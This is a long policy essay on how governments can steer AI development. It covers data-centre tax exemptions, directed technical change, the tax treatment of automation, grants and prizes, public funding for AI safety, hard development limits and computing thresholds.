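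State tax exemptions with no limit on their total cost are the most likely to disappoint. Texas legislators could not have foreseen in 2013 that the AI boom would make their exemption so expensive, but they could have limited its total cost. With a limit of 50 million dollars, more than three times the original estimate, they would have had to vote again before the cost reached billions. Wisconsin's decision is harder to defend, because its legislators knew that nobody had estimated the cost.

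Virginia's extension of its exemption to 2050 also looks like an avoidable mistake. The exemption had ten years left, so legislators could have waited to learn more before deciding. Extending it early achieved little beyond reassuring investors. The state Senate was trying to end the exemption a year later.

Tax credits for companies that already plan to spend hundreds of billions are less promising than the general evidence on research credits suggests, because much of the money will probably go to higher prices for scarce chips and higher pay for scarce researchers. Grants for basic research and safety testing are less risky because they cost much less and outsiders gain from the results even if the companies advance quickly. These grants still need checking, since a safety grant may pay for work a laboratory had already planned.

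### Why tax breaks are hard to end

A spending programme usually needs money in each budget, but a tax exemption continues until someone changes the law. Huffman says that no exemption "should run on autopilot". The cost of an exemption can also grow without a vote, because any company that meets the conditions can claim it.

Companies that benefit also lobby much harder than the taxpayers who bear the cost. Fifteen organisations hired 59 lobbyists to push for Wisconsin's exemption, which passed as one of 14 items in a last-minute budget motion.

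States also compete with each other for data centres. Suppose two states each collect 100 million dollars from data centres if neither offers an exemption. If only one offers it, that state collects 120 million because data centres move there, and the other collects 40 million. If both offer it, each collects 60 million. Each state collects more by offering the exemption, whatever the other does, but both would collect more if neither offered it. Ohio's governor vetoed an earlier repeal because he feared it would make the state less competitive. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the industry had long defended its Virginia incentives by threatening to move elsewhere.

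That threat weakens when other states also withdraw their exemptions or restrict construction. Virginia's Senate Democrats counted on this when they demanded more revenue in 2026. It may also explain why so many states acted within a few months of each other, after years when few did.

The hardest question is what to do about companies that have already built. Georgia's governor vetoed a suspension in 2024 because he thought it was too abrupt. In Virginia, opponents of repeal, including the governor, argued that it would break a promise to companies. The dispute held up the state budget for four months (The Franklin News-Post). A company that invested because a state offered 15 years of tax relief has a fair complaint if the state takes it away after five. Other companies may also trust the state less and demand larger incentives.

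However, much of the cost remains if existing data centres keep their exemptions. Texas has certified 138 data centres, 59 of them in 2026. One repeal bill would let them keep the exemption until their terms end, so the state could go on losing revenue into the 2040s. Huffman's bill would end the exemption for everyone on the day the bill takes effect. Ohio's bill would leave existing agreements in place and stop new exemptions only from October 2027, which gives companies a reason to apply before then if the state resumes considering applications.

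Texas could also withdraw the exemption from companies that haven't met its conditions, which would not break a promise. Auditors have reviewed 20 certified facilities, and six did not meet the law's requirements. The state could start there, and check the other 118 before it decides how much it owes them.

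## Changing direction with subsidies, prizes and public purchasing

Texas gives a data centre the same tax exemption whether the AI it runs helps nurses or replaces them. A government that cares about the difference has to make one line of research more attractive than the other. Economists study what draws researchers to one line of research over another under the name "directed technical change". Much of their evidence comes from energy, because governments have tried for decades to move research away from fossil fuels.

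### Why research follows the leading line

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built the standard model. The economy can produce something in a clean way or a dirty way. Each scientist works on whichever promises more profit, and every improvement builds on earlier ones in the same line. Profit depends on the following:

- **Productivity:** Making a good machine 10 per cent better is worth more than making a poor one 10 per cent better.
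- **Market size:** The line that employs more workers buys more machines.
- **Price:** The backward line produces less, so its output sells for more. This favours research on the backward line.

When buyers can easily replace one product with the other, the price effect is too weak to offset the other effects. All the scientists then choose the leading line, which increases its lead and gives them even more reason to choose it the next year.

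If both lines are equally easy to improve, research on the lagging line earns roughly this fraction of what research on the leading line earns:

(A_lag / A_lead)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

- A_lag and A_lead are the quality of each line's machines.
- α is the share of income spent on machines, which the authors set at one third.
- ε is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. The authors use 3 and 10.

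Suppose the clean line is half as good as the other and ε is 3. Research on the clean line then earns about 40 per cent as much, so a subsidy has to add roughly 150 per cent to its profits before scientists will switch. If they then improve it by 2 per cent a year while the other line does not improve, it catches up after 35 years. The government can then stop paying, because scientists will choose the clean line for their own profit.

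If the government waits ten years, the leading line improves by another 22 per cent. The subsidy then has to start at about 230 per cent and last 45 years, so it ends twenty years later than it would have without the delay. The economy also grows more slowly during the switch, because scientists are improving machines that few people use yet. At first it takes three years to grow as much as it otherwise would have in one, or four years if the government has waited.

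The table shows what Acemoglu and colleagues estimate delay would cost in climate policy, as a permanent percentage cut in consumption.

| Delay | ε = 10, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 10, discount rate 1.5% | ε = 3, discount rate 0.1% | ε = 3, discount rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.04 |
| 20 years | 13.37 | 0.73 | 3.88 | 0.10 |
| 30 years | 16.49 | 0.79 | 5.52 | 0.20 |

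The loss from a ten-year delay varies by a factor of about 200, mostly because of how much weight people give to the distant future. Delay causes some loss in all of these examples, but the model isn't enough to show that the loss is large.

They also recommend a pollution tax to reduce current emissions while the research subsidy changes future technology. In one of their examples, a government that used only the tax would have to set it 40 times higher at the start than a government that used both.

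A temporary subsidy is enough only if the two products are close substitutes (here, an ε of at least 1.5). With weaker substitutes, the subsidy moves scientists to clean research but dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. If the products are complements, meaning people need both together, research moves to the less advanced technology without a subsidy.

An AI system that helps call-centre staff and one that replaces them do much the same job for an employer, so a temporary subsidy might tip research from one to the other. Safety research is different because companies need it alongside more capable models, not instead of them. They will spend too little on it for as long as other people bear part of the harm, so a government that subsidises it should probably expect to keep paying.

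The model also assumes that progress in one line doesn't help the other, although its results still hold if the lines share some knowledge. Lines of AI development share a lot of it. The same foundation model can power an assistant for accountants or a system that replaces them, so the lagging line may never fall far behind. That reduces the harm from waiting, but it also means that a subsidy for assistants can improve the systems that replace accountants.

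### Evidence from car patents

*Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested these ideas on car makers and their suppliers. It counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and patents for combustion engines as dirty, using data from 80 countries over several decades. It used fuel prices, including tax, as a proxy for a carbon tax.

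Firms face different fuel prices because they sell in different countries. According to *Green Innovation*, lecture slides by co-author Hémous (2024), the researchers calculated each firm's fuel price from the countries where it had held patents before the study period, so its later success at inventing electric cars couldn't affect the price they assigned to it.

Firms that faced higher fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Firms also tended to keep working on whichever type they and nearby inventors already had experience with. The study therefore supports both parts of the theory, that research follows past research and that prices can redirect it.

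Hémous also separates combustion patents that save fuel from those that don't. When fuel prices were 10 per cent higher, firms filed about 8 per cent fewer patents that don't save fuel. Fuel-saving patents may have risen slightly, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. A government that makes a dirty technology more expensive may therefore also encourage firms to improve it.

*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) also finds ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices. In one study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, air conditioners became cheaper while energy prices were stable, and became more efficient after oil prices rose.

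This evidence is about fuel prices, which car buyers see at the pump. An AI system's effects on workers and safety have no such price, so a government would have to choose projects itself or find something to measure.

### What people want to steer AI towards

Daron Acemoglu expects firms to put too much effort into saving labour, and he wants more AI that helps workers do new things. His lecture *Distorted Innovation* (2023) is about whether the market gets the direction of technology right.

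*Steering Technological Progress*, by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, examines when it is better to steer technology than to let it develop and compensate the losers. It finds that steering is worth more when taxes and benefits are an inefficient way to help people.

Suppose a system that replaces workers would earn its owners 100 and cost workers 30, while a system that assists workers would earn owners 40 and workers 20. The total gain is 70 from the replacement and 60 from the assistant. A government could allow the replacement and transfer 50 from owners to workers, leaving workers with the same gain of 20. If delivering each dollar of help costs $1.10, owners pay 55 and keep 45, which is more than they would get from the assistant. If it costs $1.30, they pay 65 and keep 35, so the assistant is better for owners and no worse for workers. At $1.20, both groups do equally well under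 either system.

Korinek and Stiglitz also find that steering stops being the best policy if machines make most labour nearly worthless. Designing technology around jobs that hardly pay makes little sense, so governments should then rely more on redistribution. A programme to support worker-friendly AI could therefore become a mistake after ten years, even if it was right at first.

Others care more about the order in which dangerous and protective technologies arrive. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), recommend delaying technologies that raise risks and speeding up those that reduce them. A protective technology can make a risky one safer, defend people against it or replace it.

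Suppose AI systems that can break into hospital computers will arrive in two years, and systems that can repair the weaknesses will arrive in three. Hospitals would then be exposed for a year. Speeding up the repair system or delaying the attack system by six months would halve that period. But a country can fund the repair system on its own, while a delay works only if foreign developers join in.

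Research meant to improve safety often serves other purposes too. A program that finds weaknesses in hospital software is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Training models on human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop, also made chatbots much easier to sell. Funders should therefore consider who will be able to use a result first, as well as what the researchers intend.

*We Must Act Now*, the economists' statement of July 2026, mainly calls for incentives and institutions "to steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society". Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, organised it. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, Acemoglu speaks of an "urgent need to redirect AI", and Brynjolfsson wants AI to complement people "rather than simply imitate them".

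The statement doesn't name any policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the organisers won such broad agreement by keeping the text "tight and vague". The signatures therefore show that many economists share the aim, but not that they support any particular subsidy or tax.

*A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a critical essay published the same week, warns that politicians will notice the urgency and miss the call to understand the problem first. It notes that members of Congress have already proposed halting data centre construction and taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It adds that the EU's privacy law increased market concentration, although legislators understood the technology of 2016 much better than anyone now understands AI. The statement did ask for research as well as action, but it did not specify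 which action.

### How taxes already favour machines

Governments already influence the direction of AI through the tax system. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, but equipment and software at about 10 per cent in the 2010s and about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

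If wages are taxed at 30 per cent, an employer has to spend about 143 dollars for a worker to receive 100. If income from machines is taxed at 5 per cent, a machine has to earn only about 105 dollars for its owners to receive 100. A firm can therefore profit by replacing a worker with a machine even when using the machine costs society more. Wider use of such machines also gives researchers a bigger market for new ones.

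Equipment is taxed so lightly because companies can deduct its whole price at once. Suppose a company pays 21 per cent tax on its profits and buys a machine for 100 dollars. The deduction saves it 21 dollars, so it has invested only 79. It then keeps 79 per cent of what the machine earns, so its percentage return is the same as it would be without company tax. Taxes on shareholders raise the overall rate a little, and deductions for interest lower it.

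Under the 2017 reform, this full deduction began to shrink in 2023 and would have ended in 2027. The 2025 tax law made it permanent and also let companies deduct domestic research, including software development, in the year they pay for it. The effective rate on equipment is therefore likely to stay near the 5 per cent that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated. The law also gave some workers deductions for tips and overtime, but these end after 2028 and don't reduce payroll taxes, so most of the gap remains.

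Using a model, they calculate that the best set of taxes would raise employment by about 4 per cent. Many economists would object to the remedy. Workers with better equipment usually produce and earn more, so heavier taxes on equipment could lower wages. Payroll taxes also pay for pensions, so people who value their future pension may be less discouraged from working than the tax rate suggests.

A government could instead narrow the gap by taxing labour less. It would have to replace the lost revenue from other sources, but it wouldn't have to raise the price of machines that make workers more productive.

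### Whether officials can tell which AI will replace workers

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, doubts that governments can steer AI at all. EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* begins with the laser, which its inventor still called "a solution seeking a problem" in 1964, years after he built it. If inventors can't foresee how people will use their inventions, officials are unlikely to do better.

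EIG focuses on what economists call "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without raising productivity much. Self-checkout machines are the usual example. Customers do the cashier's work, but the shop saves too little to cut prices noticeably or hire people for other jobs. Governments would have a reason to discourage such technologies if they could recognise them.

To do so, an official would have to predict whether people will use a system to help with a task or to do all of it. The same program can correct a worker's advertising text or write the whole text itself. The official would also have to predict how much more a firm using the system will produce, and whether the firm, its suppliers and its customers will hire more people as a result. A technology that is disappointing today may also lead to a much better one.

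EIG gives the example of telephone operators, many of whom lost their jobs when AT&T introduced mechanical switches. Those who found new work often earned less. But young women who later entered the labour market found other jobs without much loss of pay, and mechanical switches led to the digital ones on which modern communications depend. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and not try to choose the technology.

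The telephone example is persuasive, but only for cases where a machine takes over one occupation while others are hiring. If AI takes over many office jobs within a few years, the next group of young workers may find fewer jobs open to them. Helping displaced workers would still be sensible, though it would cost far more.

EIG also expects large AI companies to influence any attempt to steer AI development, because they understand the technology better than regulators do. This applies to subsidies as well as rules. If a government subsidized AI that "complements humans", companies would describe their products that way, and the largest would help define the term.

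These objections are strong against a ministry that wants to sort AI products into good and bad ones, but weaker against changing how the government taxes workers and machines, which doesn't require classifying products. They are also weaker against funding safety research, because officials can decide they want a better way of testing models without forecasting employment. EIG itself finds research grants acceptable because the people who award them don't ask how an invention will affect the demand for labour.

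### When it is better to improve the harmful technology

People who worry about backing the wrong line of research often suggest backing several. Gans accepts that this can be useful, and his model includes a reason why markets diversify too little. Scientists who join the most popular line consider their own chance of success but ignore how much they lower the chances of others working on it, so too many join. But he also finds that a government should sometimes direct more research to a technology that has already proved harmful.

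His model has two technologies, A and B, and two periods. Half of all industries are better suited to A and half to B. In each period, a fixed number of scientists divide between the technologies, and a success raises a technology's quality by one step. Each technology may turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using it.

Suppose the first version of a technology is worth 100 to the industry it suits best, and the second version is worth 200. If the technology is harmful, either version does damage of 150 there. Benefits and damage are smaller in industries it suits less well, and half as large on average.

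Suppose that only A succeeded in the first period and that it proved harmful. The government can now encourage scientists to improve A or to develop B, which has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful too. If they improve A and everyone uses it, society gains half of (200 − 150), or 25. If they develop B instead, society can expect half of (100 − 0.4 × 150), or 20. The government should therefore direct most of the effort to A. B becomes the better choice if its chance of being harmful is below one in three. At 20 per cent, for example, B is worth 35.

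To compare policies using the same numbers, assume that scientists have a 50 per cent chance of success if they all work on one technology, and a 25 per cent chance if a quarter of them do.

| Policy once A has proved harmful | Scientists working on A | Expected benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 84% | 1 |
| Ban on research into A | 0% | −14 |
| Ban on using A | 0% | 10 |
| Tax on A equal to its harm | 12% | 13 |
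| Liability for harm from A or B | 36% | 14 |
| Best possible | 66% | 15 |

The research ban does worst because firms keep using the harmful first version and nobody is allowed to improve it. A ban on use avoids that harm but also gives up the chance of a second version worth having. The tax keeps that chance, but Gans assumes that a government can tax a technology only after it has proved harmful, so B goes untaxed and too many scientists move to it. Liability works better because B's developers know that they may also have to pay for harm. It still doesn't achieve the best result, because a firm whose product is worth 100 can't pay for damage of 150.

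Gans proves this order for his model in general, with ties in some cases. It depends on several assumptions that matter a great deal for AI:

- The damage is worse than the benefit of the first version but smaller than the benefit of the second. If it were 250, nobody should use A in either version, and improving it would be pointless. Gans says that the case for bans is then stronger.
- The damage stays the same as the technology improves. If it grew in proportion to quality, a harmful technology whose first version did more damage than good would never become worth using.
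- Society can stop using a technology after one period without lasting damage.

The model therefore suits an AI system that sometimes gives bad tax advice, because the harm from each error is limited and a better system may be worth having despite the errors. It is much less suited to a system that can help design weapons, because the danger probably grows with the system's ability and may be permanent. Acemoglu and Lensman focus mainly on that kind of harm, which largely explains why they are more cautious than Gans.

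People who award subsidies should compare the cost of fixing the leading technology with the cost of finding out whether its rival is any safer. A rival may look safe only because few people have used it.

### Grants, prizes and promises to buy

A government that has chosen a direction for AI development can pay for it through subsidies, prizes or public purchasing. These differ mainly in what officials need to know beforehand and who loses money if the research fails.

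| Tool | What officials have to know | Who pays if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted grant | Which problem matters and which team is likely to solve it | Taxpayers |
| Prize | Which result they want and how to check it | Contestants |
| Advance purchase commitment | Which product they want, how many units and at what price | Developers, until the product meets the standard |
| Ordinary procurement | What the agency needs and whether a product works | The supplier, or the agency if it pays for development |

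A prize lets the government pay only for success without choosing a team in advance, but it has to be large enough to compensate contestants for the risk of losing. Suppose ten equally good teams would each have to spend 10 million dollars, and there is a 60 per cent chance that one of them will succeed. Each team then has a 6 per cent chance of winning, so the prize has to be about 167 million dollars before it is worth entering. On average the government pays 60 per cent of that, or 100 million dollars, which is as much as all ten teams spend, including those that fail.

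Small teams may be unable to enter a prize contest because they have to spend money before they can win any. DARPA, the US military's research agency, dealt with this in its AI Cyber Challenge by giving seven small companies 1 million dollars each at the start. Contestants built systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about 150 dollars a task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received 4 million dollars.

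The contest worked partly because DARPA knew where it had hidden the flaws and could test whether a repaired program still ran. A prize for AI that helps workers would be much harder to judge. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant let customer-support staff resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. A government could award a prize for results like these, but they would also let a company handle the same work with fewer staff. The government would have to follow employment and pay for years to know whether it had rewarded a product that helped workers.

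Grants suit early research, where nobody can describe the result in advance, but officials awarding them may specify too much. Sabrina Howell and colleagues compared firms that narrowly won US Air Force research awards with firms that narrowly lost. Winners were more likely to attract venture capital and sell to the military when firms could propose their own ideas, but winning made little difference to a firm's later success when the Air Force had described the technology it wanted. An agency that funds AI safety could describe the problem, such as detecting when a model deceives its users, and let applicants propose the method.

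Ordinary procurement has the greatest effect when the government is the main customer. In 1962 the US government bought practically all the integrated circuits that American companies made, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. To do this, it needed to know only what its own equipment required. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about 50 dollars to under 3 dollars, and private buyers were buying most of the output.

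The US government is in a much weaker position as a buyer of AI. In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business chatbot to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. An agency that pays so little can't expect OpenAI to change how it trains its models. Governments probably have more influence in fields where they buy a large share of the output, such as education, public health care and defence. A health service could, for instance, buy only diagnostic systems that show doctors the evidence behind each suggestion.

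Procurement can also entrench the leading technology, because public buyers prefer products with a track record. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear reactors, where from 1962 American regulators accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts". An AI contract that requires five years of experience with a particular kind of model would have a similar effect.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

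An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or that companies don't yet make enough of. The best-known one was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. Companies had little reason to build factories for customers who couldn't pay.

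In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised 1.5 billion dollars to companies that agreed to supply a fixed number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than 3.50 dollars a dose. Each company received an extra 3.50 dollars on its early doses until it had used up its share of the money. The donors aimed for 200 million doses a year, and a company's share depended on how much of that it agreed to supply.

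Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline each initially promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of the target, so each could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or 225 million dollars. This covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses, roughly the first two years of supply. For the remaining eight years, each company had to sell at 3.50 dollars or less. The donors thus paid for new factories while protecting poor countries from a high price later.

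Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the programme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that use of the pneumococcal vaccine in poor countries caught up with the worldwide rate about five years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment helped, but the comparison covers only two vaccines, which also differed in other ways.

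Médecins Sans Frontières objected that most of the money went to two large companies whose vaccines were already close to approval. The objection is fair if the aim was to encourage invention. The commitment probably did much more to expand production than to change the direction of research. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India, sold at about 2 dollars a dose, joined only in 2020, the programme's last year.

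The donors also had an advantage that a buyer of AI would lack. Their 2007 description of the vaccine they wanted, including the strains it had to cover, was still useful ten years later. If a government promised today to buy a tool that finds hidden instructions in AI models, developers might change how their models work before a company had built it, and the tool could then pass the agreed test but be useless.

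Such a commitment would have to be short, perhaps two or three years, and an independent panel would need the power to update the test with the newest models. But developers would then bear the risk that the panel changed the test, so they would ask for a higher price. If the right test is likely to change within a year, a grant is better.

### Public money for AI safety research

Governments do fund AI safety research, though the amounts are small. The table lists some of the main programmes.

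| Programme | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, Britain: tests advanced models and researches safeguards | About £66 million a year |
| Safeguarded AI, from ARIA, Britain's agency for high-risk research | £59 million over several years |
| The Alignment Project, an international fund led by the AI Security Institute | £27 million by early 2026, partly from companies and charities |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from the US National Science Foundation | 20 million dollars, partly from philanthropy |
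| US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to 10 million dollars in fiscal 2024 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years |

If the multi-year programmes spend their money evenly over about four years, the total is roughly 140 million US dollars a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest more than that every two hours in 2026. Jones's calculations would justify spending more than 310 billion dollars a year in the United States alone, over 2,000 times the programmes' total.

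The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. Other countries also pay for such research, AI companies do a lot of it themselves, and a good idea about how to test a model can cost very little. There are also too few researchers to use 310 billion dollars next year, and nobody knows how much the money would improve safety.

Even so, too little public funding seems a bigger risk than too much. Doubling these programmes would cost another 140 million dollars a year, less than a third of the cost of Georgia's tax exemption for data centres in fiscal 2025. Little would be lost if the research led nowhere, but a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour would make later decisions about regulation easier. If the path-dependence argument is right, starting early would also help, because each result gives later researchers something to build on.

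A grant to a company may pay for safety research that the company had already planned. This is less likely at a university, which has fewer other sources of money, but universities need access to advanced models and enough computing power to study them. A government could offer universities computing time instead of cash, or require companies that receive grants to give outside researchers access to their models.

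Public funders can also learn which grants work. Reviewers usually agree about the best and worst applications but disagree about those in the middle. An agency could choose among the middle ones by lottery and compare the winners with the losers three years later. The comparison would show how much of the research would have happened without the grants, and would take little work beyond following up the applicants.

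## Choosing between bans, limits, taxes and liability

Grants and prizes can make safer research more attractive, but they don't stop a company from selling a harmful product. To prevent or discourage that, a government can ban the product, limit what the company may do, tax the activity, let victims sue, or make the company disclose what it knows. Officials need different information for each, and companies find different ways around them.

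### Bans and licences

A ban works best when officials can describe the harmful product precisely and hardly anyone has a good reason to make it. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent nearly meets both conditions. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a company may not sell such a system unless it has built in adequate technical safeguards. Even under this narrow ban, officials must decide which safeguards are adequate.

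Most AI abilities are useful and dangerous. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for policymakers, gives the example of a model whose ability to discuss virology in detail could help someone develop a weapon or a vaccine. Banning that ability prevents both uses. Officials can protect vaccine research by banning only the harmful use, but then they have to watch what millions of people do with the model.

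People also get around bans. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italians quickly turned to tools for evading internet blocks.

Under a licensing system, officials judge each model before its release, so legislators don't have to describe every danger in advance. But the licensing agency needs staff who can quickly tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Companies will train their models to pass the agency's tests, which may not make the models safe. LawAI considers prevention most valuable when harm is hard to reverse or arrives fast, as with a fake video released days before an election.

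### When a regulator needs a hard limit

A company usually learns about the risks of its technology before the government does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask what a regulator should do if it doesn't even know how, or how quickly, the company will learn. They assume, as in their later *Technology Speed Limits*, that nobody can undo development and that the company wants to take it further than society would.

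One of their examples, which uses invented numbers, shows the danger. If the technology is safe, each unit of development brings a gain of 1. If it is harmful, the company loses 1 per unit. Society loses the same amount plus a tenth of the square of the number of units, so it loses 20 on 10 units. A company that is 60 per cent sure the technology is safe expects to gain 0.2 on every unit, so it has no reason to stop.

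| Units developed | Company's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 |
| 100 | 20 | −380 |

Society's expected loss is limited only by how far the company can go. A tax of 0.3 per unit would stop this company. But if its private tests instead left it 70 per cent sure that its technology was safe, it would expect to gain 0.4 on each unit, so it would pay the tax and continue. At 100 units, society's expected loss would be 260, and the tax would have raised 30. A higher tax only increases the confidence a company needs to continue, until the tax reaches 1. It then takes the whole gain, and even a company that knew its technology was safe would have no reason to develop it.

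Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the worst outcomes come from slowly growing optimism. A disaster could reveal the harm at any moment, and each step without one makes the company slightly more confident, just enough to continue when society would stop given the same information. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harm comes in rare, extreme events, such as pandemics.

In their model, a flat fee combined with a hard limit gives the best guaranteed result. In the example, the fee is 1 and the limit is 5 units. A company that is 60 per cent sure expects to gain 1 from 5 units, so it is still willing to pay the fee. Because the fee does not rise with each unit, the company stops as soon as bad news makes further development unprofitable. Society is more cautious than the company, so it wants to stop then too. If no news arrives, the company stops at the limit, where society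 expects to break even on the technology and has collected the fee. A regulator that cared little about the revenue would set the limit closer to 2.5.

The limit can deprive society of much of the benefit when the technology is good. If the company had sound reasons to be 95 per cent sure that it was, society would want 90 units and could expect to gain 40.5, but a limit of 5 units would reduce the expected gain to about 4.4. The regulator can't solve this by asking the company how confident it is, because any company that wanted to continue would claim to be sure. Koh and Sanguanmoo again propose an adaptive limit, which makes the regulator's own expertise valuable. They say a tax can also protect society if it rises steeply enough.

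Their result doesn't mean that ordinary taxes always fail. Suppose a harmful technology cost society a constant 3 per unit, while the company still lost 1. A tax of 0.5 per unit would leave the company with a gain of 0.5 if the technology was safe and a loss of 1.5 if it was harmful. Both are half of what society gains or loses, so the company would stop exactly when society wanted it to. The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in 1974: when officials are unsure what controls will cost, a price tends to work better if each extra unit does about the same harm, and a limit tends to work better if harm rises steeply. The choice between a tax and a limit for AI therefore depends heavily on whether the damage accelerates as models become more capable, which is more plausible for weapons than for bad tax advice.

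### Why computing thresholds age

A limit needs something that officials can count. Most legal thresholds for AI are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 order used 10^26. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a global ability to pause AI, favours such thresholds because they are objective and let officials intervene early. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers all thresholds imperfect because most risks increase gradually, while a threshold sharply separates companies that must comply from those that need not.

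Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, ten times the EU threshold, and that requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. After about 2.1 years, developers could train a model with that capability without reaching the threshold. In general, if the requirement starts at C and is divided by r each year, it reaches a threshold T after log(C/T) / log(r) years.

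| Yearly fall in computing needed | Capability starts at 10 times the threshold | Capability starts at 100 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| To a third | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| To a tenth | 1 year | 2 years |
| To a sixtieth | 7 months | 13 months |

At the slowest of these rates, making a threshold ten times stricter therefore keeps it effective for only about two more years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses that rate, at which a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would then have to watch many more chip owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the computing needed to train a given model falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. If a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a catastrophically dangerous model, computing thresholds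 would probably be useless.

A fixed threshold also catches more models over time, because companies use more and more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. The EU already faces this problem. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their companies. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, but that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

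The threshold has to rise over time if legislators want to cover only the few most advanced developers. One way is to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that this rule would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. If legislators instead want to catch a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall, even though it will then cover many harmless models. A rule tied to the largest training run would stop covering last year's dangerous model as soon as a rival trained a large enough one.

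Some risky models fall well below the threshold. ESM3, a model of proteins, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the EU threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as posing systemic risk, because the AI Act lets the Commission judge capabilities directly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that a count of training calculations may also miss the source of reasoning models' abilities, since these models gain much of their ability from extra calculations while they answer. A company whose model is above the threshold can contest the EU's presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the threshold implies, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

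Ageing also weakens the hard limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. They suggest training calculations as one possible measure of development. If methods improve threefold each year, a company held to 10^26 FLOP can build after two years what would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A fixed limit therefore loosens every year, even if no one has decided that the technology is safer. Computing power is more useful for choosing which models officials should test than for deciding which are safe.

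### Taxes on AI

To set a tax, officials need an activity they can measure and a rate that reflects its harm, but they don't need to know how companies should reduce that harm. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe how a developer might respond to a tax on the electricity AI uses. The developer could make its models give shorter answers, switch part of the work to more efficient algorithms, or raise its prices. Higher prices also reduce electricity use, because customers then use the service less.

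Faivre and Cen also see practical advantages in a tax. Tax authorities already have auditors, and even small firms have accountants, so a tax may burden a start-up less than having to produce new safety documents. The revenue could pay for oversight or support people harmed by AI. In the United States, tax laws can pass the Senate with a simple majority under a special procedure, whereas most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes.

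The hard part is choosing what to tax. They compare several possibilities for the strain that data centres put on electricity and water supplies:

| Tax on | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Use of AI services | Training of new models |
| Purchases of computing time | Training and use on rented machines | Companies with their own data centres, unless the law covers internal use |
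| Electricity and water at data centres | All training and use there | The difference between AI and other computing |

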